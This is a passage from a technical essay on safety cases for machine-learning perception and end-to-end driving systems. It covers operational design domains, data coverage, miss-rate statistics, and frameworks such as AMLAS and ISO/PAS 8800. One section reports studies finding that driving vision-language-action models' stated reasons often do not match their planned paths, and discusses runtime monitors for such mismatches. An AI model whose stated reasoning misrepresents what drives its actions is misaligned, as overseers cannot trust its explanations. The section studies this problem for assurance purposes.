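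Measurement error matters even for observable attributes. If the rain sensor can read up to 0.5 mm/h too low, the motorway function has to hand over at a reading of 2 mm/h to stay within its true limit of 2.5 mm/h. A boundary found inside a network, like the actual operating domain that Ryan and McDermid seek, would first have to be translated into conditions that a sensor or driver can observe.

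### What changes when developers retrain the model

Retraining can change the conditions in which a model works, even if the recordings cover the same conditions as before. A new version may detect more vehicles in low sun and fewer in tunnels, so a domain inferred from performance applies only to one version of the model, used with a specific camera and confidence threshold. A fleet that runs two versions needs separate evidence for each.

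If developers recalculated the boundary after every model update, the ODD would keep changing for drivers and operators. It is more practical to keep the published ODD fixed and require each new version to meet the performance limits everywhere within it. Developers would narrow the ODD immediately if a version in service failed somewhere inside it, but widen it only after new tests. Data-based domains also change as recordings accumulate, and Christensen and colleagues leave how to update them in a controlled, certifiable way to future work.

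### The objection that the ODD shrinks to fit the model

If developers may exclude every condition in which the model fails, any model can pass. Wiesbrock describes the ODD as setting the boundaries within which a system must work properly. On that view, test results show whether the system meets the requirement, and redrawing the ODD afterwards changes the requirement to fit the results.

ISO/PAS 8800 offers a partial reply by requiring developers to report any requirement met in only part of the input space to the team responsible for the wider system. According to Hawkins, they must also list the system's known weaknesses and the parts of the input space where each occurs. The model's developers therefore can't hide a weakness in fog by deleting fog from a table. That team can demand a better model or renegotiate the requirement, for instance so that the system must operate only up to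 a certain level of fog.

The layered ODDs that Kaakai and colleagues use for aircraft make this easier to track. The camera model's domain can shrink while the vehicle's stays the same if something else, such as radar, covers the difference. If nothing does, the vehicle's ODD has to shrink too. Reporting makes that choice visible but doesn't guarantee a good decision, since the wider team may be just as keen to release the product. Reviewers should be able to compare the original ODD with the reduced one and see how much driving the change removes.

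Developers should also ask whether the vehicle can avoid what the new ODD excludes. A car that measures visibility can stay parked in fog, or stop when fog sets in, but it can't control whether it meets a pedestrian in dark clothes. Excluding such pedestrians from the ODD would improve the test results without making the car less likely to encounter them, so developers have to make the system safe around them or withdraw it from the places and times where they are likely to appear.

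## Writing and maintaining the data-coverage argument

The data-coverage argument is the part of a safety case where developers claim that the data are sufficient for the ODD and present their evidence. They have to state their claims, evidence and assumptions separately so that reviewers can challenge each step.

Reviewers can't trace a requirement to part of a neural network as they can to lines of conventional code. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, point out that reviewers also can't judge the tests by code coverage, because a single random input can run most of the code. Thomas and Conrad suggest dividing the ODD into many narrow domains, then checking that the training data represent each one and that the model performs well in it.

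Safety engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard type of diagram in which each claim branches into narrower claims until a piece of evidence supports each one directly. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of AMLAS, uses this notation. Reusing an argument from another safety case can be dangerous if it doesn't suit the new system. To reduce that risk, the paper provides patterns that keep the general structure of an argument and leave developers to fill in the details of their own system.

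### A claim tree for pedestrians at night in rain

Take an invented function that drives in one city, by day and night, at up to 50 km/h and in rain of up to 2.5 mm/h. Its developers claim that the risk to pedestrians at night in rain is acceptable, and support this with six narrower claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|
| The attributes are the right ones | Hazard analysis, and a search for groups of unexplained misses | Dark clothing matters more than rain, and nobody listed it |
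| The labels are accurate | Measured rainfall, and a second annotator's check of the pedestrian boxes | Annotators overlook the same pedestrians as the detector |
| The data are sufficient | Numbers of pedestrians, nights and streets, compared with the data requirements | Most of the pedestrians are on a few well-lit crossings |
| The test set is independent | A log of how developers split the data and who has seen the test results | Developers used earlier results to improve the model |
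| The detector misses at most 1% of pedestrians | 2 misses in 640 encounters | The encounters come from only 40 nights |
| The rest of the system handles the remaining misses | Tests of radar and braking on pedestrians the camera missed | Radar misses the same pedestrians |

As with the motorway function, the detector has to find each pedestrian reliably before the car comes within stopping distance of them. The stopping distance here is about 26 metres, assuming the same reaction time and wet-road braking.

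If the 640 encounters were independent, two misses would be few enough to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. But each night included 16 encounters. A correlation of 0.05 between encounters on the same night reduces the effective sample to 366, which is too small to support the 1% limit even if there had been only one miss. The developers need to record on more nights.

Label errors also make the miss rate unreliable. Suppose annotators overlooked 20 pedestrians in dark clothes, and the detector missed all of them too. The true result would be 22 misses in 660 encounters, or 3.3%. These pedestrians have no boxes, so checking the existing boxes can't reveal them. The developers have to search the recordings using data from another sensor, such as lidar or a thermal camera.

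How separate the test set must be from the training data depends on where the car will drive. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of Cityscapes, which keeps all images from one city in the same set, so that no street appears in both training and test data. If a function will operate in only one city, the car will keep driving on streets from the training data, so testing on those streets is fair if the test drives took place on other nights. The result won't carry over to another city, however. Hawkins and colleagues also want a log of the measures that kept test data away from developers. For more critical models, they suggest separate teams or organisations for development and testing.

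The last claim in the table is necessary because Thomas and Conrad expect a learned component alone to fall short of the integrity that most safety-critical applications require. They recommend architectural measures such as a second, dissimilar model, a conventional algorithm that checks the first model, or a plausibility check against a map. Slowing down can also help, because the city car needs only about 11 metres to stop at 30 km/h, but the developers would then have to measure the miss rate at that distance. *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* says that a safety case limited to an ODD is incomplete until developers ensure that the vehicle won't leave it. For the city car, they would need to show that it responds safely when the rain exceeds 2.5 mm/h during a journey.

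A reviewer could accept everything about the data and still reject the 1% limit. AMLAS assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct and leaves their justification to the wider safety case. Thomas and Conrad show how unsettled such limits are for trains. The German project safe.trAIn considers a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate. Comparing the system with a human driver is difficult because simple estimates assume one human error per 1,000 hours, while recent work suggests that drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility.

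### How three frameworks divide the argument

| Framework | Starting point | Division of the argument | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | Safety requirements from the hazard analysis | Stages of development | Generic about how neural networks fail |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety requirements on the AI system | Evidence from four phases of work | Sets no limits to meet |
| safe.trAIn | A list of 22 AI safety concerns | One branch for each relevant concern | The list may be incomplete |

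In AMLAS, developers argue that the data requirements are sufficient to make a safe model possible and that the datasets meet those requirements. They support the second claim with validation results and a log of their decisions during collection, processing and augmentation. A separate part of the argument covers the model's performance on independent data.

AMLAS (Hawkins et al.) lets developers justify shortfalls in their data, and reviewers are likely to challenge those justifications. In one example, a sign detector has 43 classes, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of occlusion, or 16,856 combinations. AMLAS accepts that data for most practical systems can't cover every combination, but expects developers to identify the gaps and explain why they don't make the system unsafe. These explanations take the place of missing data, so they need evidence of their own.

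*Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) lists four phases in ISO/PAS 8800: choosing the AI approach and design, specifying and collecting data, analysing safety, and verification and validation. Each phase supplies evidence, but the specification leaves the detailed requirements to each project, so two developers could follow it and accept very different miss rates.

*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) describes how the safe.trAIn project built its argument for a driverless regional train that has to detect obstacles on the track. Developers start with known weaknesses of AI, such as lack of robustness, and break each one down until they can measure it, for instance as performance in fog. They then write a "verifiable requirement" that the evidence either meets or doesn't. Some requirements depend on judgement, such as approval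 of a design choice by a set number of independent experts. The paper warns that fixed thresholds can create false confidence, because it may be unclear how a component's score affects the safety of the whole system.

Zeller and Schnitzer report that the project found suitable methods for many of the 22 concerns but couldn't demonstrate that it had dealt with four of them:

- the gap between synthetic and real data
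- unreliability in corner cases
- uncertainty, which the project didn't address
- data drift, for which methods exist but the project hadn't applied them

Publishing these gaps makes the argument more useful to a reviewer than claiming success throughout would. The project's treatment of concept drift is less convincing. It considered drift irrelevant because the obstacles wouldn't change much, remarking that "a human will not evolve during the lifetime of a regional train". But what people ride can change much faster, as with the electric scooters that Abrecht and colleagues mention.

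The project relies on *Approach for Argumenting Safety on Basis of an Operational Design Domain* (Weiß, Zeller and colleagues, 2024) to address the concern that the ODD itself is inadequate. The paper describes how to define an ODD, maintain it during development, and provide evidence that it is sufficiently complete and consistent. Consistency is easier to establish than completeness, because software can check whether an ODD both permits and forbids the same condition. Evidence that engineers followed a careful process makes completeness more plausible, but can't show that they found every relevant condition. A shared vocabulary helps reviewers look for omissions, and Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, reports that the project's ODD taxonomy for railways became a standard, DIN DKE SPEC 99004.

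The AMLAS structure is the better basis for an argument because it connects the data to a hazard, while a list of concerns is most useful for finding objections. Neither solves the problem of completeness. Zeller and Schnitzer point out that an AMLAS safety case for pedestrian emergency braking was huge even with a very restricted ODD, and that it was unclear whether the case was complete. They don't claim that lists of concerns are complete either.

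Hawkins and colleagues state that developers shouldn't use AMLAS on its own, since it covers only the learned component. ISO/TS 5083:2025 gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating the safety of a whole level 3 or level 4 driving system, so it helps support the claim that other parts of the car can handle the detector's misses. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and lists many topics it must address, but sets no minimum performance for a perception model. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds tied to particular claims, so that developers can tell when a claim stops being true.

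### Using a catalogue of concerns to find objections

Abrecht and colleagues list 14 safety concerns about deep learning in perception. All of them apply somewhere in the pedestrian argument:

| Part of the argument | Concerns |
|---|---|
| Attributes | Limits on specifying the ODD; mismatch between intention, specification and implementation |
| Labels | Poor labelling |
| Sufficient data | Poor coverage; data biases; mismatch between the data and the place of use |
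| Independent test set | Leakage between datasets |
| Miss rate | Metrics that ignore safety; unknown predictions in rare cases; brittleness; side effects of choices in building the model |
| Handling by the system | Unreliable uncertainty estimates; incomprehensible models |
| Every part | Changes in the world over time |

Some of these lead to objections that are missing from the first table. Brittleness can make a detection flicker from one frame to the next, so detecting a pedestrian in a single frame shouldn't count as finding them reliably. Adding many images of night rain to the training data may also make the detector worse in other conditions. Abrecht and colleagues note that a late prediction can be as harmful as a wrong one. At 50 km/h the car travels 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, so the developers have to include processing time when judging whether the detector found a pedestrian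 soon enough.

### A reviewer's checklist

Reviewers can find many weaknesses before looking at an image:

| Sign of a weak argument | What to request |
|---|---|
| A coverage percentage without the attribute list | The list, the bin edges and the date when developers fixed them |
| Strata chosen after testing | The dated test plan, or new data for the chosen strata |
| Frames counted as independent | The number of encounters, drives and nights |
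| Only an average miss rate | Results for each stratum, with intervals |
| A test set used for several versions | A log of every test and of what developers learned from it |
| A confidence threshold chosen for the test | Results at the threshold the vehicle uses |
| Synthetic test images with no real counterparts | A comparison of failures on matched real and synthetic images |
| "Experts approved the data" | The criteria, and examples of data the experts rejected |
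| Gaps excused as unimportant | The exposure, the possible harm and a test of the excuse |
| No unresolved weaknesses | The list of concerns that developers considered and how they closed each one |

### What has to be redone after a change

A change rarely invalidates the whole argument, but it can invalidate claims that nobody meant to touch:

| Change | Claims that lapse | Evidence developers can reuse |
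|---|---|---|
| Developers retrain the model | Miss rate and handling by the system; attributes need another check | Labels, data counts and unused test data |
| They replace the camera | Sufficient data, miss rate and handling by the system | Weather records, routes, and old images for training |
| They add a city to the ODD | All claims as applied to the new city, including exposures | The argument for the old city, if the model is unchanged |
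| The world drifts | Potentially any of them, without warning | Whatever a recent sample confirms |

AMLAS requires developers to repeat its deployment process for every update to the component. The old test set can show which encounters a retrained model has started to miss, but it becomes weaker evidence each time developers learn from the result. Suppose ten versions each have a miss rate at the limit and a 5% chance of passing. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be about 40%. Results on the same test set are correlated, which lowers that figure, but developers should still reserve some unused nights for each release.

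After replacing a camera, developers can mount the old and new ones on the same car and compare them. If the new camera is never the only one to miss a pedestrian in 500 independent encounters, its additional miss rate is below 0.6% with 95% confidence. Adding that to the old camera's 1% limit gives 1.6%, so the comparison alone doesn't support the original claim. If the 500 encounters are a fair sample of night rain, testing the new camera on them directly is better, because it could then miss one pedestrian and still meet the 1% limit. Abrecht and colleagues note that images from other cameras can still add variety to training data and help in robustness tests.

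Developers have to find out how a new city differs from the old one. Fraunhofer IKS recommends keeping separate views of the conditions that are possible, expected and currently supported. If trams are common in the new city but absent from the old one, they belong in the possible and expected views but not yet in the supported one, and this difference shows which data to collect. Developers also shouldn't assess a small new sample only as part of a large old one. If they combine 1,000 encounters from the old city with 50 from the new one, even a 10% miss rate in the new city adds less than half a percentage point to the combined miss rate.

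Drift is harder to handle because no engineering decision triggers a review. Abrecht and colleagues list changing seasons, ageing sensors, fashion and new technology among its causes. Developers can set a date to test a fresh sample even if nothing seems to have changed, and decide beforehand which result would lead them to suspend the claim.

### Checking the assumptions in service

Field data can show that an exposure estimate is wrong. Suppose the developers assumed that 2% of pedestrian encounters happen at night in rain, but measured 3.6% over a year of driving. At the permitted miss rate of 1%, the stratum's contribution to the overall miss rate rises from 0.02 to 0.036 percentage points. The detector's result in night rain remains valid, but the developers have to recalculate the total risk.

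A team needs to estimate exposure without relying on the detector's pedestrian counts. If the detector misses 20% of pedestrians in some condition, the log will contain only 800 of every 1,000 encounters there, so encounters in the conditions where it performs worst will look rarer than they are. A clock and a rain sensor can measure how far the car drives in night rain, and people can then label a random sample of recordings from those drives to estimate pedestrians per kilometre. If the driving function hands control to the driver or stops in heavy rain, its logs will also contain too little of that weather to estimate how common it is.

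A year without a collision is weak evidence of a low miss rate, because many missed pedestrians are never in danger. A better safety performance indicator would be the share of pedestrians whom the detector first finds less than 26 metres away, despite their being visible earlier. A rise in that share would give developers reason to doubt the claim before anyone was hurt. The indicator would still leave out pedestrians the detector never finds, so developers also need to check recordings with another sensor.

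Hawkins and colleagues require developers to monitor the assumptions behind the argument throughout operation and respond when they fail, for example by handing control to a driver when the light falls below the level in the ODD. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance go further and turn the safety argument for automated parking into a Bayesian network. The network combines evidence about the data, the model's robustness and the adequacy of testing with measurements of current conditions, such as rain and light. It then estimates how likely the detector is to work correctly and how uncertain that estimate is.

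If a runtime estimate makes the car slow down or stop in time, it can support the claim that the system handles the remaining misses. It shouldn't count as independent evidence of a low miss rate, because it rests partly on the same data and tests. If nobody thought to test the system on pedestrians in dark clothes, the estimate may stay high when one appears. Abrecht and colleagues also warn that neural networks' uncertainty estimates have the same generalisation problems as their other predictions, and that calibration gets worse on unfamiliar data.

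To use such warnings as evidence, developers need to measure how often a warning comes early enough before a miss. They need at least six independent misses, all preceded by a timely warning, to show with 95% confidence that at least 60% of misses are. The city function's detector missed two pedestrians in 640 encounters, so at that rate the developers would need about 1,900 encounters to observe six misses.

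## End-to-end and foundation-model driving systems

The city function's safety argument depends on a pedestrian detector whose misses developers can count. Many newer driving systems have no separate detector, or have one whose output the planner can ignore. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as end-to-end if developers train all of it to produce a driving action or a path, even if it contains recognisable perception modules.

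Developers usually begin with imitation learning. They record people driving, then adjust the model until its paths come close to the human ones:

planning loss = average distance between the model's path and the human driver's path

This loss has no term for pedestrians. It does not penalize a model for overlooking a pedestrian if the human driver would have taken the same path without the pedestrian there. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe a second stage, reinforcement learning, that rewards the model for safe, smooth driving that needs few human interventions. Much of this stage uses rare events from the fleet or a simulator.

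### The main designs and the systems in use

Abbaspour and colleagues sort end-to-end systems into three families.

**Jointly trained modules.** UniAD, a widely studied research model, links detection, tracking, mapping and forecasting to a planner in one network. Developers train the modules on labelled objects and the paths human drivers took, and can inspect the objects the model detects.

*GGDriver* (2026) and *World4Drive* (2025) plan without explicit perception and train without perception labels. *GGDriver* generates candidate paths and learns to score them. *World4Drive* learns an internal representation of how the scene will develop.

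**Vision-language-action models** are foundation models trained on broad collections of images and text and then adapted to driving. They typically write one or more sentences about the scene and output a path. Examples include AutoVLA, SimLingo and NVIDIA's Alpamayo models.

According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12 (2024) replaced everything between the cameras and the car's controls with a single neural network, and versions 13 and 14 added audio input and reasoning over several seconds. Drivers have to supervise it throughout. Tesla began a camera-only robotaxi pilot in Austin in June 2025, with a safety driver in the passenger seat. NVIDIA released an open-source driving agent in early 2026, and Rivian plans to train large driving models on data from its own fleet. Guan and colleagues left proprietary systems out of their survey where developers had published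 too little to compare them. Most of the evidence on how end-to-end systems fail comes from research models.

### Where the link from the ODD to the data breaks

Suppose the developers of the city function replace its detector and planner with an end-to-end model. The ODD stays the same, and they can still tag and count their own recordings. The steps in between become harder:

| Step | Jointly trained modules | No explicit perception | Vision-language-action |
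|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the miss rate | Possible, but the planner may not rely on the detections | There are no detections to count | The text may mention a pedestrian, but the path may not depend on the text |
| Count the data by condition | Possible | Possible | Possible for driving data, but not for undisclosed pretraining data |
| Find the cause of a failure | Partly possible from the detections | Only by experiment | Only by experiment, because the stated reason may be wrong |
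| Contain an update | Joint training can change every module | Any update can change all behaviour | A new foundation model can also change all behaviour |

A test in *Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to find the cause of an end-to-end model's failure. In a simulated storm at night, a child runs across the road, and the two models tested, LEAD and SimLingo, both hit the child. The child was visible to LEAD's cameras for 1.2 seconds before impact at 21 km/h, and to SimLingo's camera for 0.65 seconds before impact at 36 km/h. Neither model braked steadily. Developers could check when a separate detector first output a box for the child. Here, the model may have failed to register the child, expected the child to stop, or approached too fast (braking at 5 m/s² for 0.65 seconds reduces speed by only 12 km/h). *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026)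 confirms that the source of an error in an end-to-end system is often hard to identify.

Developers can set a limit on the outcome instead. For example, they might require that the car fail to slow in time in at most 1% of encounters with a pedestrian in its path on a rainy night. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 299 independent encounters without a failure, just as it would for a detector. Developers can reuse recordings of those encounters to test every later version of a detector, but each new version of a driving model has to drive the encounters again, on the road or in simulation, because its actions change what its cameras record next.

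An end-to-end model's actions can also take it outside its training data. Guan and colleagues explain that once a model departs from what a human driver would do, it may enter situations that are rare in the recordings, and its errors then compound. A car that is half a metre off-centre and heading for the kerb may still be well within the ODD, on a dry road at noon. Human drivers seldom get into that position, so the data contain few examples of recovering from it. Data requirements for an end-to-end model therefore need to cover the vehicle's position and heading as well as the weather and the road.

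Even if a supplier disclosed its pretraining data, the billions of captioned images would be too varied to tag by ODD attribute, and few would show a road from behind a windscreen. Abbaspour and colleagues mention membership inference, which estimates whether a model saw a given example in training, as a way to detect test scenes that leaked into a vision-language-action model. Developers can't use it to find out how many of the pretraining images show pedestrians at night in rain.

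The effects of an update are also harder to contain in an end-to-end system. Replacing the planner in a modular system leaves the detector's miss rate unchanged. When one training run adjusts the whole network, recordings collected to improve motorway merging can alter how the car treats pedestrians in the rain. Abbaspour and colleagues apply the principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything" and warn that retraining can unpredictably affect properties already verified.

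Nebot and Berrio Perez argue that models trained on enough fleet data respond appropriately to construction zones, emergency vehicles and bad weather without anyone programming them to. If so, a model may be able to handle conditions that its tagged data doesn't cover. But having the data doesn't guarantee ability either. LEAD and SimLingo scored 94.7 and 85.1 out of 100 on Bench2Drive, a standard simulator benchmark. On 100 Safe2Drive routes with work zones, jaywalkers and hidden pedestrians, they scored 40.0 and 41.0, although their training data included the simulated towns.

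### Whether the planner uses the detections

Developers of jointly trained modules can still measure the miss rate of the detection output, but that rate matters for safety only if the planner relies on the detections.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, tested this by deleting the network's internal representation of one object at a time:

reliance on an object = distance between the planned path with the object and the path without it

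They compared this with a physical estimate of whether the object was relevant, meaning that it could affect the car, based on its position, speed and class. In SparseDrive, another jointly trained model, relevant objects had on average 9.5 times as much influence as irrelevant ones. In individual frames, though, the most influential irrelevant object moved the path as much as a relevant one did.

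The usual open-loop test would not have revealed this. It compares the model's path with the one a human drove in the recording, and the car never follows the model's path. When Guo and colleagues suppressed the irrelevant objects, the open-loop results changed by less than 0.1 metres. They also cite earlier work in which removing all perception input left such scores almost unchanged, because the car's own speed and direction largely determine where it will be a few seconds later.

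The audit can fail in bad weather because its physical estimate uses the network's own detections, multiplied by their confidence. If the model detects a pedestrian in fog with a confidence of 0.1, the estimate is low even if the pedestrian is directly ahead, and the audit could flag the planner's reliance on that pedestrian as spurious. Guo and colleagues' tool for suppressing flagged objects while the car is driving could then remove a real pedestrian. The audit also can't assess objects the network misses.

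*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) fed UniAD's detections, forecasts and road masks to sixteen textbook planners, with no detailed map. In the HUGSIM simulator, nine of them drove better than UniAD's own planner. The detections therefore contain enough information to drive on, but the learned planner used it less well than a conventional program could. A system can score well on perception and still drive badly. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) similarly questions whether finer internal representations, which improve perception scores, also improve planning.

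Developers should therefore report the miss rate for an auxiliary output alongside a measure of how much the planned path depends on that output in the same stratum. For the city function, they could take rainy night scenes with pedestrians the car should slow for, delete each pedestrian from the network's representation, and count how often the planned path changes. If it rarely changes, a low miss rate does little to protect pedestrians.

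### Whether the stated reason explains the path

A vision-language-action model that writes "slow down for the pedestrian" seems to solve the problem of finding causes. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested whether the text influences the driving. They edited the text that four models had generated, for instance by changing "nudge left" to "nudge right", and let the model finish its path. To allow for sensitivity to mere wording, they subtracted the change that a paraphrase caused:

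effect of the meaning = path change after the edit − path change after a paraphrase

They then compared the effect with that of blanking out the cameras. In Alpamayo-1.5, the most responsive model, changing the text's meaning moved the path 14% to 19% as much as blanking the cameras did. AutoVLA and ORION responded more to having their text deleted or replaced with filler than to having its meaning changed.

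A simpler test compared the direction in the text with the side on which the path ended:

| Model and dataset | Path matched the stated direction |
|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) |

The Alpamayo result is about what a coin toss would give, but it may exaggerate the problem because a car that nudges left within its lane on a road that bends right will still end up to the right. AutoVLA's high score doesn't show that its text controls its path, since changing the text's meaning had little effect. The text and the path may both follow from the model's navigation instruction. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that some designs produce the text and the path separately from the same visual features, partly because generating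 long explanations is too slow for real-time driving.

Manalu and colleagues also edited objects out of the camera images. The missing object no longer appeared in the models' text, which is good evidence that the text depends on the scene, but the path didn't always match the revised text.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) tested models on withheld German and American driving data. The training methods that produced the most accurate paths were among the most likely to produce reasons inconsistent with the model's action. Another method made the reasons more consistent but reduced path accuracy by about 5%.

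*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes checking for such mismatches while the car is driving. A monitor that applied the direction test to Alpamayo-1.5 would have raised an alarm in 84 of the 155 scenes, too often to be useful. Agreement between the model's text and its driving wouldn't establish safety either, because a model can fail to detect a pedestrian, write "the road is clear", and drive on.

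### Driving tests by condition

In a closed-loop test, the model's output moves the car, and the car's new position determines the next image. This makes it the natural replacement for testing a detector stratum by stratum. Sahu and colleagues report how many Safe2Drive routes included each kind of failure:

| Failure | Model | Clear day | Foggy dusk | Stormy night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a fixed object | LEAD | 9/34 (26%) | 10/33 (30%) | 7/33 (21%) |
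| Hit a fixed object | SimLingo | 6/34 (18%) | 4/33 (12%) | 16/33 (48%) |
| Left the permitted lanes | LEAD | 8/34 (24%) | 7/33 (21%) | 6/33 (18%) |
| Left the permitted lanes | SimLingo | 6/34 (18%) | 7/33 (21%) | 12/33 (36%) |
| Got stuck | LEAD | 11/34 (32%) | 13/33 (39%) | 9/33 (27%) |
| Got stuck | SimLingo | 6/34 (18%) | 4/33 (12%) | 9/33 (27%) |
| Ran a red light | LEAD | 3/34 (9%) | 0/33 | 0/33 |
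| Ran a red light | SimLingo | 4/34 (12%) | 0/33 | 2/33 (6%) |

The share of routes on which SimLingo hit fixed objects was 31 percentage points higher on stormy nights than on clear days, with a 95% margin of about 21 points either way. The three weather groups add up to 100 routes, so each route appears to have had only one kind of weather, and the stormy routes may have been harder. That is less likely because LEAD drove the same routes and hit fixed objects slightly less often in the storm than on clear days.

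Sahu and colleagues suggest that LEAD's lidar and radar explain the difference, since SimLingo uses only a camera. That is plausible, but the two models also differ in design and training. Sahu and colleagues also interpret the red-light failures on clear days as a sign that the models misinterpret visible signals. But there were only seven failures in all, and the clear-day routes may have had more traffic lights. LEAD had no red-light failures on 33 stormy routes, which shows with 95% confidence only that its failure rate there is below about 9%.

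*WZPlanner* (Sahu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses a better design, replaying each of 76 simulated work zones in clear weather, fog and a storm, so that any difference between conditions comes from the weather and not the route. Over 211 of these runs, SimLingo averaged 59.3 out of 100, while a model 40 times smaller, designed and trained for work zones, reached 63.0 with a camera and 64.4 with lidar added. This is some evidence that targeted data still matter, although the small model's design and labels differed too. SimLingo averaged only 33.3 on the 75 work-zone routes in Safe2Drive, which shows how little the label "work zone" specifies.

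Tests on real roads avoid a simulator's artificial rain but produce far fewer results. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) tested a car with mud or raindrops on the windscreen, in glare, on wet roads and under heavy cloud, with three runs in each condition. Even if all three runs were perfect, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63%. *World4Drive* uses a larger set of data, sorting nuScenes recordings into sunny and rainy, day and night, and reports better planning than an earlier model in the difficult conditions. But the recordings are of human driving, so the results don't show whether the model could recover from its own mistakes.

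### What fleet mileage can show

Large fleets produce far more driving than any planned test. Abbaspour and colleagues report that Tesla's system has taken in over 9 billion miles of supervised driving, and they give 10 billion as the threshold for safe unsupervised driving. They also report that Waymo's critic model flags poor driving in over 100 million autonomous miles.

Total mileage doesn't show how the miles were divided between driving conditions or versions of the model. Suppose one version drives 300 million miles without a serious crash. If crashes are independent, its serious-crash rate is below one per 100 million miles with 95% confidence. But if night driving in heavy rain makes up 0.1% of those miles, the same record shows only that the rate in those conditions is below one per 100,000 miles. Developers have to restart the count after each update unless they can show that the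 new version drives at least as well as the old one.

Supervision makes the record harder to interpret. If a driver brakes for a pedestrian the system missed, the fleet records a safe mile. Developers can count interventions, but cautious drivers intervene unnecessarily, and drivers who trust the system may intervene too late. For the city function, developers would have to review a random sample of pedestrian encounters at night in rain, including those without an intervention, and judge whether the system would have slowed in time.

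### Specifying and tracing the training data

Abbaspour and colleagues set out to give guidelines for end-to-end datasets. They require developers to map every AI safety requirement and every aspect of the ODD to dataset requirements. These include:

- the distance driven or volume of data collected in each country, to represent different driving rules
- weather, light and type of road
- minimum numbers of distinct objects, signs and traffic lights, with occlusion and lane recorded
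- "Chain of Causation" annotations, which connect what is visible in the scene to the driving decision
- training and test data from different places, with successive frames kept together

They attribute the demand for causal annotations to "modern standards", but they cite NVIDIA's Alpamayo, and Manalu and colleagues found that its stated reasons are only weakly coupled to its paths. Their worked example is a perception model that labels pixels, so it doesn't show how to derive a requirement for a planner. For the city function, such a requirement would have to specify behaviour. It might require recordings of at least 500 occasions when a human driver slowed for a pedestrian at night in rain, on at least 100 different nights. Developers would justify these numbers by how performance changes as they add data.

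Automatic tagging makes such counts feasible for a fleet, but most tags for a rare condition can be wrong, as the heavy-rain example showed. If 0.1% of the 310,895 clips in NVIDIA's PhysicalAI dataset show heavy rain at night, the same tagger would tag about 6,500 clips, and only 4% of those tags would be correct. People could check all 6,500, but they could check only a sample of the tagged clips in a fleet archive a thousand times larger.

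Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, propose restoring traceability with version trees, which record the data behind each version of a model. They expect these records to let developers trace every improvement or decline to the scenarios added or removed. A version tree shows what changed, which is essential for any investigation, but it can't identify the cause if an update added 20 batches of data at once. To find the cause, developers would have to retrain the model 20 times, leaving out one batch each time, and another 190 times to test every pair. They would also need to repeat these runs, because two training runs on identical data can produce different models. Data attribution methods try to estimate these effects without retraining, but developers would still have to check the estimates against some real retraining.

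Xu and colleagues also propose choosing data by value instead of quantity:

value of a scenario = w₁ × risk + w₂ × the model's uncertainty + w₃ × distance from the training data

The weights w set the importance of each term. The score is useful for deciding what to collect next, but it makes a poor data requirement because it changes with every version of the model. It can also be too low for scenarios in which the model is confident and wrong.

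### Adding a separate safety channel

The most direct way to address these problems is to add a conventional detector that can override the end-to-end model. *Commit2Drive* (2026) observes that guaranteed constraints on vision-language-action planners rely mainly on rule-based programs and "shields" outside the planner. A shield might check the planned path against obstacles detected by lidar and radar, and brake if the path conflicts with them. Developers can then derive a miss-rate limit and data requirements for the shield's detector from the ODD in the usual way.

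As with redundant sensors, the shield helps less if it and the end-to-end model fail on the same pedestrians. Suppose the model fails to slow for one pedestrian in 1,000, and the shield's detector misses 1% of pedestrians. Both fail once in 100,000 encounters if their failures are independent, but once in 5,000 if the detector misses 20% of the pedestrians for whom the model fails to slow. The shield therefore shouldn't use the end-to-end model's own detections, even though the textbook planners drove well using UniAD's detections.

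A shield also covers only the hazards its rules describe. One that checks for obstacles wouldn't have stopped LEAD from running red lights, and one that brakes too readily can cause rear-end collisions. A shield is still the strongest of the replies for hazards such as hitting a pedestrian, because developers can test the detector and the braking rule separately. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests a hybrid in which end-to-end modules keep interpretable interfaces and report on the quality of their own data. That would help with debugging, but self-reports from a jointly trained network are weaker evidence than readings from an independent sensor.

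### Safety cases for end-to-end systems

Published safety arguments for these systems have so far concentrated on questions other than data coverage. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) offers two patterns based on SimLingo, which accepts instructions from the user. One is an argument that the system rejects dangerous instructions, such as reversing towards a pedestrian, and the other is an argument that it carries out safe ones. Accepting instructions creates hazards that a detector doesn't have, but developers would still need a separate argument that the training data suffice for the ODD.

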